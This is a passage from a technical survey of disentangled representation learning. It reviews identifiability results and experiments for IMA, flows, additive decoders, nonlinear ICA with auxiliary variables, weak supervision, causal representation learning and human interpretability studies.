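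The IMA contrast measures departures from this condition. It is the average, over the factors' values, of

Σ ln‖∂f/∂s_i‖ − ln|det J|,

where ∂f/∂s_i is the Jacobian column for factor s_i and |det J| is the volume that the columns span. For the data point (3x, y), the contrast is ln 3 − ln 3 = 0 with the code (x, y), and ln 5 − ln 3 = 0.51 after a 45-degree rotation. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), it is zero only when the columns are orthogonal, and reordering the factors or stretching them individually doesn't change it.

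IMA excludes many of the false solutions from the section on independence, including Darmois's construction and many rotated-Gaussian codes. One such code gave the heart at (0.9, 0.5) the new values (0.82, 0.18). If x and y have orthogonal effects of equal size, the effects of the two new values meet at about 48 degrees there, so the code violates IMA's condition. But these exclusions don't prove that IMA rules out every false solution.

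In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) studied how much various restrictions on the decoder guarantee when the factors are independent.

| Restriction on the decoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Conformal: columns orthogonal and, at each point, equally long | Factors identifiable up to order, sign, shifts and a common scale, if at most one is Gaussian (with slightly different conditions for two factors) |
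| Columns orthogonal | Factors locally identifiable; the general question left open |
| Volume preserved | Factors not identifiable, even locally |

Local identifiability means, roughly, that no gradual change can turn the true solution into a false one, though separate false solutions may exist. These results concern the decoder and the distribution of the data, so they don't guarantee that training finds the right solution. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended IMA to data with more dimensions than factors, such as images, and found that it still avoids several of the known ambiguities.

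The condition can fail in simple cases. Two speakers standing close together reach every microphone in almost the same proportions, so their columns are nearly parallel, but linear ICA can still separate them. In dSprites, moving an upright ellipse sideways and moving it up have orthogonal effects on the pixels, because the overlapping changes cancel by symmetry. For an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees they don't cancel, so even the true x- and y-positions violate the assumption. For an upright square, the true positions satisfy the condition, but so does code B, which uses their sum and difference, because the two movements have orthogonal effects of equal size.

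### Orthogonality when all combinations are possible

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes orthogonality and a factorized support, meaning that all combinations of factor values are possible. The factors can still be statistically dependent. The paper's example is a ball on a field, whose position can be described by its x- and y-coordinates or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. The factors have orthogonal effects in both descriptions. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the longest distances occur only at certain angles, so the two assumptions together select x and y. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, they would select distance and angle.

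Each assumption excludes false codes that the other allows. Code B can have orthogonal effects but leaves out combinations, while the rotated-Gaussian code includes every combination but doesn't have orthogonal effects. The proof that only the true factors remain runs as follows:

1. Suppose two decoders satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data. A function h converts the codes of one into the codes of the other. Because both decoders have orthogonal columns, the Jacobian of h is a rotation or reflection, R, between two steps that only stretch individual dimensions.
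2. All combinations are possible, so each set of codes fills a box once its dimensions are suitably stretched. h must map the faces of one box to the faces of the other. On each face, this makes R pair the dimension that is constant there with a single dimension of the other code.
3. An edge belongs to several faces, which together pair up all the dimensions. Along an edge, R can therefore only reorder dimensions or flip their signs, and it cannot change from point to point.
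4. Edges in every direction meet at a corner. R therefore doesn't change there when any one dimension varies alone. A further assumption extends this to several dimensions varying together, and the smoothness of the functions extends it to the whole box.

The two codes can then differ only in the order of their dimensions and in how each one is stretched or flipped.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption in step 4. Suppose R rotates by an angle of z₁z₂. Moving away from (0, 0) along either axis causes no rotation, but moving along both does. The paper excludes such cases by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors act together would be a mechanism that belongs to no factor. The assumption compares two decoders, so examining the true decoder alone is not enough to check it. The theorem also requires that a power series can describe the decoders around every point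 and that the factors have limited ranges. A separate theorem allows unlimited ranges if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the decoder behaves regularly at the extremes.

The main experiments used artificial vectors with three, six or nine factors, generated so that the assumptions held. The 720 models trained were normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that compute an exact probability for each data point. Flows without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data but consistently failed to recover the factors. With the IMA contrast added as a penalty, many recovered them almost perfectly, and results were similar for dependent and independent factors. This supports the theory when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show that the factors of ordinary pictures meet them.

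A further experiment on dSprites and 3D Shapes replaced a β-VAE's separate noise with a more flexible distribution. This removed the pressure towards orthogonal columns but left the KL term in place. The average DCI disentanglement score over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' test, and with a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that VAEs with little noise favour orthogonal columns. The flexible distribution may also have made training harder, so the loss of orthogonality may not explain the whole drop.

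### Entropy-ordered flows on photographs

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, train an entropy-ordered flow (EOFlow), a normalizing flow with the IMA contrast as a penalty, weighted by λ. Calculating every column of the Jacobian takes a lot of computation for images, so they choose one column at random for each image and use its length to estimate the total over all columns. Training then takes 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow.

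A flow has as many latent dimensions as the data, which is 2,352 for colour pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. After training, Galperin and Köthe rank these dimensions by how widely the pictures vary along each one, measured as entropy. Users can then keep as many of the top dimensions as they need and set the rest to zero. Galperin and Köthe prove that PCA is the best solution for a linear decoder, but they don't prove that nonlinear EOFlows recover the true factors. They aim for repeated training to find the same features.

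To measure stability, they compared how the dimensions of two trained models change the same CelebA photographs. They matched the dimensions in pairs and counted a feature as stable if the squared cosine between the two effects averaged at least 0.5.

| Model | Stable features on CelebA | Attribute score on CelebA | dSprites: MIG / DCI | 3D Shapes: MIG / DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOFlow, λ = 1 | 121 | 0.72 | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.52 |
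| EOFlow, λ = 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.41 |
| FactorVAE | 16 | 0.72 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.42 |
| Ordinary flow | 0 | 0.00 | – | – |
| PCA | 653 | 0.52 | – | – |

With longer training, the EOFlow with λ = 1 reached 154 stable features. The VAEs had only 32 latent dimensions, so they could not have come close, but Galperin and Köthe report that VAEs found at most about 20 meaningful features regardless of code size.

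PCA's 653 stable features show that stability alone is weak evidence of disentanglement. PCA gives nearly the same answer each time because the data largely determine its axes, whether or not these match any factor. The EOFlow with only 25 stable features had the best attribute score, which uses labelled properties of the faces. Results were mixed on the artificial pictures, where the factors are known: EOFlow had the highest DCI on 3D Shapes, but β-TCVAE had a higher MIG there and a higher DCI on dSprites.

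Many EOFlow features affect only a small part of the picture, such as the direction of the eyes or a pair of glasses. With λ = 1, the most local feature affected about 3% of the pixels, whereas every feature of the other models affected more than a quarter. Galperin and Köthe also shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way and trained new models. After reversing the shuffle, they found the same features, including eye direction and glasses. Learning the features therefore didn't require information about which pixels were neighbours. Galperin and Köthe call their interpretations of the features tentative.

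Too strong a penalty makes the flow almost linear, and stability declined when λ rose from 1 to 10. EOFlows also work less well on data that fall into separate groups, such as the ten digits of MNIST, because a flow must stretch one continuous Gaussian distribution across the gaps. This problem is mostly absent with CelebA because every picture shows a face.

### Sparse and additive effects

Other assumptions limit which parts of the data each factor affects. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), by Zheng, Ng and Zhang, uses a version of mechanism sparsity for single observations. Suppose one measurement depends on factors 1 and 2, another on factors 2 and 3, and a third on factors 1 and 3. Each pair of measurements shares exactly one factor, so the pattern distinguishes all three factors. If the factors are independent and such a pattern exists, the decoder with the fewest dependencies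 recovers them, under further technical conditions, up to their order and a separate stretching of each.

Position in a picture doesn't meet this condition. Every pixel that the heart can reach depends on both the heart's x-position and its y-position, so no set of these pixels shares only one of them. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) instead assumes that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions, so its method needs sequences or records of actions.

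An additive decoder draws a separate picture for each factor, or group of factors, and adds the pictures together. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove that such a decoder can recover the groups, up to their order and changes within each group, even when the factors are dependent. The effects must be sufficiently nonlinear. Suppose two balls have heights z₁ and z₂ and the picture is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). If the code contains u = z₁ + z₂ and w = z₁ − z₂ instead, the mixed second derivative of the picture is

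∂²f/∂u∂w = ¼(f₁″ − f₂″).

An additive decoder for u and w would need this to be zero. If the balls affect different pixels, that requires both f₁″ and f₂″ to be zero, so the mixed code is possible if and only if both effects are linear.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested an additive decoder on artificial pictures of two balls, leaving some combinations of positions out of the training data. The decoder could also generate the missing combinations. The assumption that a picture is a sum of separately drawn parts fails when one ball hides part of the other. It also fails for the x- and y-position of a single ball, which cannot be drawn separately and added.

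The Hessian penalty, which Peebles and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2020, pushes the same mixed second derivatives towards zero. A generator is additive if these derivatives are all zero. In 2021, Wei and colleagues instead penalized generators whose Jacobian columns are not orthogonal. The two penalties can give different results for the same code. For example, moving a round, blurred dot sideways and moving it up have orthogonal effects on the pixels, but the mixed second derivative isn't zero. Using x and y as separate dimensions therefore incurs a Hessian penalty but no Jacobian penalty. For a linear generator, the Hessian penalty is zero for every code, so it can't help choose between them.

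### Latent quantization

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu et al., 2023) gives each latent dimension its own short list of allowed values and uses a strong penalty to keep the network's weights small. Because the lists are short, the encoder has to build codes by combining a few values. Small weights make it harder for the decoder to treat each combination as a separate case, so each value should keep a consistent meaning.

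The evidence for this approach is experimental, and no theorem shows that it recovers the true factors. FactorQVAE, described earlier, uses a related idea in which all dimensions share one list. Without its penalty on total correlation, FactorQVAE beat β-VAE on 3D Shapes but not on MPI3D.

Quantization alone cannot identify the factors. The codes (b₁, b₂) and (b₁, b₁ XOR b₂) both have only two values per dimension, so any preference for (b₁, b₂) has to come from something else, such as the penalty on large weights.

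### Riemannian ICA

The methods described so far look for one code that works for all the data. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) introduces RICA, which looks for separate factors around one data point at a time. RICA needs the probability density of the data and a way to measure distances between data points. A network trained for another purpose can supply the distances, for example by treating two pictures as far apart if the network's codes for them are far apart.

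RICA describes nearby points by the shortest paths that lead to them from the chosen point. It then looks for orthogonal directions along which the data vary independently. If two variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of two separate terms, so its mixed second derivative is zero. RICA therefore computes a matrix of second derivatives, which Cunningham calls the disentanglement tensor:

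D = ∇² ln ρ − ⅓ Ric

Here ρ is the density relative to the chosen distances, and Ric corrects for the curvature of the space. RICA rotates the axes until every off-diagonal entry of D is zero.

In a flat space, the correction disappears. For two independent Gaussian factors with variances 4 and 1, D has diagonal entries of −¼ and −1 and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both diagonal entries −⅝ and the off-diagonal entries ⅜ in magnitude, so the original axes can be identified as the ones that make D diagonal. With equal variances, every rotation leaves D unchanged. Cunningham proves that the directions are unique, up to order and sign, if the diagonal entries all differ.

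This condition is necessary but not sufficient for independence. If the log-density contains the term −x²y², then x and y are dependent, but the term's mixed second derivative, −4xy, is zero at the origin, so RICA would find no dependence there.

Cunningham tested RICA on artificial data from four kinds of space, each described in two coordinate systems, with 32 or 36 factors. RICA reached an MCC of 1.00 in all eight cases. Linear ICA ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 and conformal nonlinear ICA from 0.35 to 0.90, depending on the coordinates. But RICA was given the true distances and density, and the data came from the model it assumes. RICA failed when the data lay so far from the chosen point that the shortest paths no longer gave a unique description. It also failed when the diagonal entries of D were almost equal.

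RICA is not yet practical for typical pretrained networks because it needs third derivatives of the encoder and the log-density of the data, which is often unavailable. Cunningham leaves open whether the directions RICA finds would help people interpret such networks.

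## Recovering factors with labels, pairs, time or interventions

A method can use information that comes with the data instead of restricting the decoder. This information may be the time of a measurement, the previous frame of a video, a few labels or a record of which experiment produced each observation. It can reveal codes that mix factors but look correct when all the data are pooled.

### How an extra variable exposes a mixed code

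Suppose x and y are Gaussian factors with mean 0, and the data come from three known conditions. x and y are independent within each condition, but their variances differ between conditions. The 45-degree rotation from the section on independence gives u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2, whose covariance is (Var(y) − Var(x))/2.

| Condition | Variance of x | Variance of y | Correlation of u and v | Total correlation of u and v (nats) |
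|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

Condition 1 alone cannot distinguish the two codes. In conditions 2 and 3, u and v are correlated while x and y stay independent, so requiring independence in every condition rules out u and v.

The method needs each data point's condition as an input. If the three conditions are equally common, pooling them cancels out the correlations between u and v. The pooled x and y are also dependent, because one factor varies widely in the conditions where the other varies little. FactorVAE's penalty on the pooled codes would therefore count against the true factors.

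The conditions must also change the factors in different ways. u and v would remain independent if both variances rose from 1 to 4 together, or if only the means of x and y changed. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner developed the general approach in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). The extra, or auxiliary, variable can be a time index, a class label or earlier data points.

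### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, use time as the extra variable:

1. Cut a time series into segments and label each data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a network to name the segment from a single data point.
3. Keep the outputs of the last hidden layer as features.
4. Apply linear ICA to these features.

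The optimal classifier depends on how much more likely a data point is in one segment than in another. The unknown mixing function multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In the example, the log ratio between conditions 2 and 1 is 3x²/8 − 0.69, and between conditions 3 and 1 it is 3y²/8 − 0.69. A network that classifies the conditions optimally therefore has to compute x² and y², or weighted sums of them, however strongly the data mix x and y. Linear ICA can then recover x² and y² from the weighted sums.

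Hyvärinen and Morioka prove this for any number of sources, given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and variances that change separately enough. Squaring removes the signs of the sources. For Gaussian sources the signs can be recovered in theory, but Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very hard to do.

In a simulation with 20 sources and segments of 512 data points, time-contrastive learning recovered the sources reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while three other methods failed. The results improved with more segments and worsened with more strongly nonlinear mixtures.

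Hyvärinen and Morioka also learned ten features from 306-channel magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine resting volunteers, cut into 12.5-second segments. A simple classifier then used these features to tell whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. It was more accurate than classifiers based on the competing methods' features, and deeper networks did better than a single layer. This shows that the features are informative, but not that they match the true sources in the brain, which are unknown.

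### The identifiable VAE

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduces iVAE, which replaces the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE with one that depends on the extra variable. The latent dimensions are still independent given that variable, but a network learns how their distributions change with it. The encoder also receives the extra variable, and training is otherwise unchanged.

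Their theorem requires enough conditions and a decoder that never turns two codes into the same picture. If k numbers describe how each factor's distribution changes, n factors need at least nk + 1 conditions, and the changes must not be combinations of one another. Only the variances of x and y change, so these two factors need three conditions, and the three in the table qualify. Under some further smoothness assumptions, the data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. However, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, a rotation always remains possible.

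On artificial data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE did not find the sources. The data met the theorem's assumptions and only iVAE had the segment labels, so the gap reflects the value of the labels more than any advantage of the network.

Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but they withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data.

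### Small, sparse changes in video

In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured how objects move in real videos by comparing more than 300,000 pairs of object outlines from YouTube clips and driving footage. Position and size usually changed very little from one frame to the next, but occasionally changed a lot.

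Their model, SlowVAE, builds this pattern into the prior. It assumes the change in each latent dimension follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. If a heart moves one unit sideways, the code (x, y) changes by 1 in one dimension, while the rotated code changes by 0.71 in both. The Laplace prior penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which is 1 for the true positions and 1.41 for the rotated ones. A Gaussian prior penalizes the sum of the squares, which is 1 for both. SlowVAE did much worse when Klindt and colleagues replaced the Laplace prior with a Gaussian one.

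The factors are provably identifiable up to order and sign if they are Gaussian at any one time, they change independently and sparsely, and the model uses the correct distribution for the changes. Under these assumptions, any alternative code must preserve the lengths of codes and the distances between them, so it can differ from the true factors only by rotations and reflections. Sparse changes then rule out all of these except reordering and sign flips.

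Real videos break some of these assumptions. For example, a pedestrian who walks towards the camera changes position and apparent size together. The table gives MCC for several kinds of data with natural motion. KITTI Masks contains outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, and Natural Sprites contains drawn shapes whose positions and sizes come from YouTube clips. PCL is the last section's contrastive method for sequences, and Ada-GVAE is a method for pairs of pictures, described below.

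| Data | SlowVAE | Ada-GVAE | PCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.15 seconds apart | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.05 seconds apart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Natural Sprites | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

SlowVAE had a clear lead only with the longer gap between frames. Correlated factors can inflate MCC, so its score of 0.80 may be too high, though the same problem affects the other two methods. SlowVAE had no advantage on Natural Sprites. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those data include shape and orientation, which MCC measures badly.

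### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses pairs of pictures in which some factors are the same and others differ, such as two frames taken before and after a robot moves one joint. The changes don't have to be small, and nobody has to record which factors changed.

The paper proves that such pairs determine independent, continuous factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if the number of changed factors is known. For every factor, there must also be two possible sets of shared factors that have only that factor in common. If x- and y-position always changed or stayed the same together, the pairs could not separate them.

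Ada-GVAE, the main method in the paper, also estimates the number of changes:

1. Encode both pictures and measure, for each latent dimension, the divergence between the two encoder distributions.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence.
3. Treat every dimension below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with their average.
4. Decode both pictures and train the network like a β-VAE.

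If only x changed between the two pictures and the method averages every dimension but one, the code (x, y) loses nothing, because y was the same in both. The rotated code changes in both dimensions, so averaging either one harms the reconstruction. But the threshold is only a rule of thumb. It gives the right number of changes for a code that is already disentangled, but if two rotated dimensions changed equally, both would be above the threshold and neither would be averaged.

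The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets. The adaptive models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled, especially when fewer factors changed at a time. Low reconstruction error on the pairs also helped identify which models would do well on later tasks. The large study of unsupervised models had found no way to identify well-disentangled models without labels.

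The more reliable methods still recover factors imperfectly. When Klindt and colleagues tested Ada-GVAE on dSprites, its DCI disentanglement score was 0.32 when a random number of factors changed and 0.39 when the changes were small and sparse. SlowVAE, which assumes small, sparse changes, scored 0.48 and 0.65 on the same data, so it beat Ada-GVAE even when its assumption didn't hold.

### A few labels

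Labels determine which code is right, so the impossibility theorem for unsupervised learning no longer applies. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) studied how few labels are enough in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. 100 images are about 0.01% of dSprites, one of the four datasets.

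"Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels" compared two uses for labels. The first trains many unsupervised models and picks the one with the best MIG or DCI score on the labelled pictures. The second adds a term to the training objective that ties each factor to its own latent dimension. With 100 labels, the second gave the best model in 70.5% of trials. A network trained on the labels alone did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled pictures.

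Locatello and colleagues also made the labels worse in ways that hurried human labelling might.

| Labels for 100 pictures | Trials in which training on the labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| At most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

These percentages compare the two uses of the labels and don't measure how good the codes were. But the disentanglement scores also fell little when the labels were coarse or noisy, so Locatello and colleagues advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely. The study of metrics found that scores based on 100 labels are noisy, but they are apparently good enough to separate better models from worse ones. There is no theorem on how many labels are enough.

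### Factors that influence one another

Causal representation learning tries to recover the factors and a graph of which influence which, without assuming that the factors are independent. For example, in a video of a heating dial and a thermometer, the dial affects the temperature, so a code with independent dimensions could not give the dial setting and the temperature a dimension each.

Interventions replace the assumption that the factors are independent. An intervention changes how one factor arises without changing the mechanisms that produce the others. Opening a window is a soft intervention on the temperature, which still depends on the dial, but in a different way. Replacing the radiator with a heater that someone sets at random is a hard intervention, because the temperature no longer depends on the dial. Neither intervention changes how people set the dial.

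Comparing data from before and after an intervention shows when a code mixes factors, much as comparing conditions did for x and y. The log-ratio of the densities in conditions 2 and 1, 3x²/8 − 0.69, has a slope of 0.75x along x and zero along y. In the rotated code, its slopes are 0.53x and −0.53x, so both dimensions appear to have changed. When an intervention changes one factor, the log-ratio involves only that factor and its direct causes. A method can therefore search for a code where the slope is zero along as many dimensions as possible.

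### Block disentanglement for a robot arm

Earlier theorems for general nonlinear data needed two different hard interventions on each factor. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) allows weaker interventions, which may be soft, affect several factors at once and have unknown targets. These interventions identify only a block, meaning the whole group of factors they affect. The learned block contains all the information about these factors and none about the others, but it can mix the factors within it.

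The theorem has two main conditions. First, every direct cause of a factor in the block must also belong to the block. In the heating example, opening the window would not be enough, because the dial is a cause of the temperature and no intervention affects the dial. Second, the slopes from the interventions must point in as many independent directions as the block has factors. The proof also assumes perfect reconstruction, independent samples and a known number of factors.

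Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on simulated pictures of a six-joint robot arm from two cameras. Their first experiment used the stronger, older assumptions, with two hard interventions on each joint, and aimed to recover every joint separately. The table compares the errors with those of RoboPEPP, a method that learns joint angles from labelled pictures.

| Mean squared error (squared radians) | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
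|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.217 | 0.035 | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.134 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The typical error was about 7 degrees for joint 2 but 27 degrees for joint 3. Acartürk and colleagues call the results comparable to those of RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels (about 6,500 labelled poses), although RoboPEPP was more accurate on four of the six joints. Training with interventions used no labels, but converting the codes into angles took 1,000 labelled samples.

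A second experiment used simulated video and broke several of the theorem's assumptions. In each set of videos, one joint moved a lot and the others slightly, and consecutive frames were strongly dependent. The network had up to 32 latent dimensions, six of which were meant to hold the joint angles. With 32 dimensions, adding the block penalty raised the share of the angles' variance explained by these six from 0.23 to 0.61, but lowered the share explained by all 32 from 0.77 to 0.67.

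This is limited evidence of disentanglement. A low score is expected without the penalty, because nothing then singles out those six dimensions. All six joints belonged to one block, so the test shows that the penalty gathers information about the joints in one place, but not that it separates them from one another. Each setting used only one random seed, and the paper has no results on real video.

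### Action-induced representations

In many physics experiments, the factors stay fixed and different actions reveal different ones. For example, weighing an object reveals its mass, and measuring the force on it in an electric field reveals its charge. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) use these differences to look for a minimal code, in which each action's result depends on as few latent dimensions as possible.

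They prove that any minimal code separates the factors that several actions share from the others. If an experimenter can weigh the object, measure the electric force or do both, a minimal code must separate mass from charge. If the experimenter can only weigh it or do both, mass still gets its own dimension, but the other dimension may hold the sum of mass and charge.

Their model, VAIR, has two encoders. One turns the observation into the means of the latent dimensions, and the other turns the action into the amount of noise in each. The KL term penalizes precise dimensions, so training fills a dimension with noise whenever it isn't needed for the action. The theorem applies to minimal codes, but the argument that training produces them is heuristic.

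Muñoz-Gil and colleagues tested VAIR on three kinds of simulated data. In an abstract example with four factors, it almost completely separated the one factor that both actions shared, but often mixed the others. In the next test, a charged object either collided with a heavier one or moved through an electric field, and VAIR had to predict its path. One latent dimension encoded the mass and the other the charge divided by the mass. The path in an electric field depends only on this ratio, so VAIR could predict the paths without representing the charge separately.

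The third test used states of two quantum bits, which take 15 numbers to describe. VAIR received the outcome probabilities of 75 random measurements and had to predict the results of 15 standard ones. It learned 15 dimensions, one for each standard measurement. A different set of measurements would have produced a different code, so the axes reflect the choice of experiments as well as the physical system. All three tests used simulated data, so it is still unknown whether the method works with noisy laboratory measurements.

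### Costs and signs of failure

| Information | Main cost | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time segments | very little, if a long recording exists | the factors' distributions change in different ways |
| Neighbouring frames | storing and processing video | few factors change much at once |
| Pairs of pictures | little if they come from video, more if someone must control the changes | some factors stay the same, and not always the same group |
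| Labels | human time | people can recognise and name the factors |
| Interventions | access to the system and many repetitions | each intervention has limited effects |
| Several actions | a separate experiment for each | different results depend on different factors |

Locatello and colleagues argue that using a few labels is more practical than the alternatives, since video takes more computation and robots are slow to interact with the world. This argument is convincing for ordinary pictures, but it doesn't apply to brain recordings, where people cannot see the factors they would have to label.

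A method can succeed at its training task even when its assumptions fail. Khemakhem and colleagues created data in which one measurement alone was enough to tell the segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the sources, because it could do the task without unmixing them. iVAE avoided this failure because it has to model all the data. But if only the means of Gaussian factors change, even iVAE can fit the data perfectly with a rotated code. Retraining it with other random seeds might reveal this, because different runs could settle on different rotations.

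False information about the factors can be worse than none. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* also tested an older method that requires a record of which factors differ within each pair. When several factors differed but the record listed only one, the method's codes got worse, especially on datasets with many factors. Ada-GVAE doesn't use such a record, so errors in one can't affect it.

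Interventions and actions can have unplanned effects. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a magnetic field that the experimenter didn't control, each action's result depended on both mass and charge. As the field grew stronger, the two latent dimensions became mixtures of the two properties. VAIR's noise levels gave some sign of this mixing, because both dimensions became precise for both actions.

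No extra variable can replace information missing from the data. Acartürk and colleagues could not recover an arm joint that was always hidden from the camera, so they had to film the arm from a second angle.

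## Whether people understand the learned dimensions

A high disentanglement score means that a code matches a list of factors. Researchers usually assume that people understand those factors, and *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) makes this assumption explicit. Researchers can compute DCI or MIG without looking at the code, yet papers often treat such scores as measures of interpretability. For example, the "interpretability metrics" in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) include a score for how well each part of a code predicts its intended measurements. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) supports its argument with traversals of galaxy images in which certain dimensions follow known factors such as radius.

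### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested people directly. Their task works as follows:

1. The program picks two codes at random and decodes both. One picture is the starting point and the other is the target.
2. The participant gets one slider for each latent dimension, or a set of buttons if the dimension is categorical. The starting picture changes as the sliders move.
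3. The screen shows how closely the two pictures agree, as a percentage.
4. The participant solves the question by reaching 90% agreement (75% for handwritten digits). They may skip it after 30 seconds of active effort (45 for digits).

Someone who knows what each slider does can set them one after another. Anyone else has to experiment.

Ross and colleagues used dSprites and their own dataset, Sinelines. Each item in Sinelines is a series of 64 values, formed by adding a straight line and a sine wave. The five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" generator whose sliders are the true factors. After a pilot in which three students thought aloud, they recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each dataset, 15 people did the slider task with all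 three models. The other 60 did a simpler task, described below.

| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Seconds per question | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 81 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 97 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 49 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 99 | 5.9 |
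| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 53 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 70 | 4.0 |

Ranking the models by the share of questions participants solved gives the same order as ranking them by DCI or MIG. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011. The difference in questions solved between the autoencoder and the ground truth was significant on both datasets. The VAE did not differ significantly from either of them, and no difference in time was significant. Even with the true factors, participants failed a quarter of the dSprites questions, so the task measures more than understanding.

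The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors. The pilot suggests this is because the Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for slope and intercept, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the object diagonally and nonlinearly. One student recognised the diagonal movement but still found it confusing and had to experiment more. Code B from the first section has a similar fault. A person may be able to describe what such a code does and still find it awkward to use, though the evidence for this is one student's experience.

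### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no known factors apart from the digit itself. Ross and colleagues tested five kinds of model on it, including a β-TCVAE that received digit labels during training and stored the digit in a separate categorical dimension. The online experiment had 105 participants, 15 for each model.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
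|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 20.7 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models more interpretable on real data. The evidence is good for the model with labels. With five dimensions, its lead over the autoencoder passed the strict threshold on one measure, the error participants accumulated while working. The evidence is weaker for the β-TCVAE without labels, where the reported averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.01 for its lead over the autoencoder in questions solved, and about 0.05 for its lead over the VAE.

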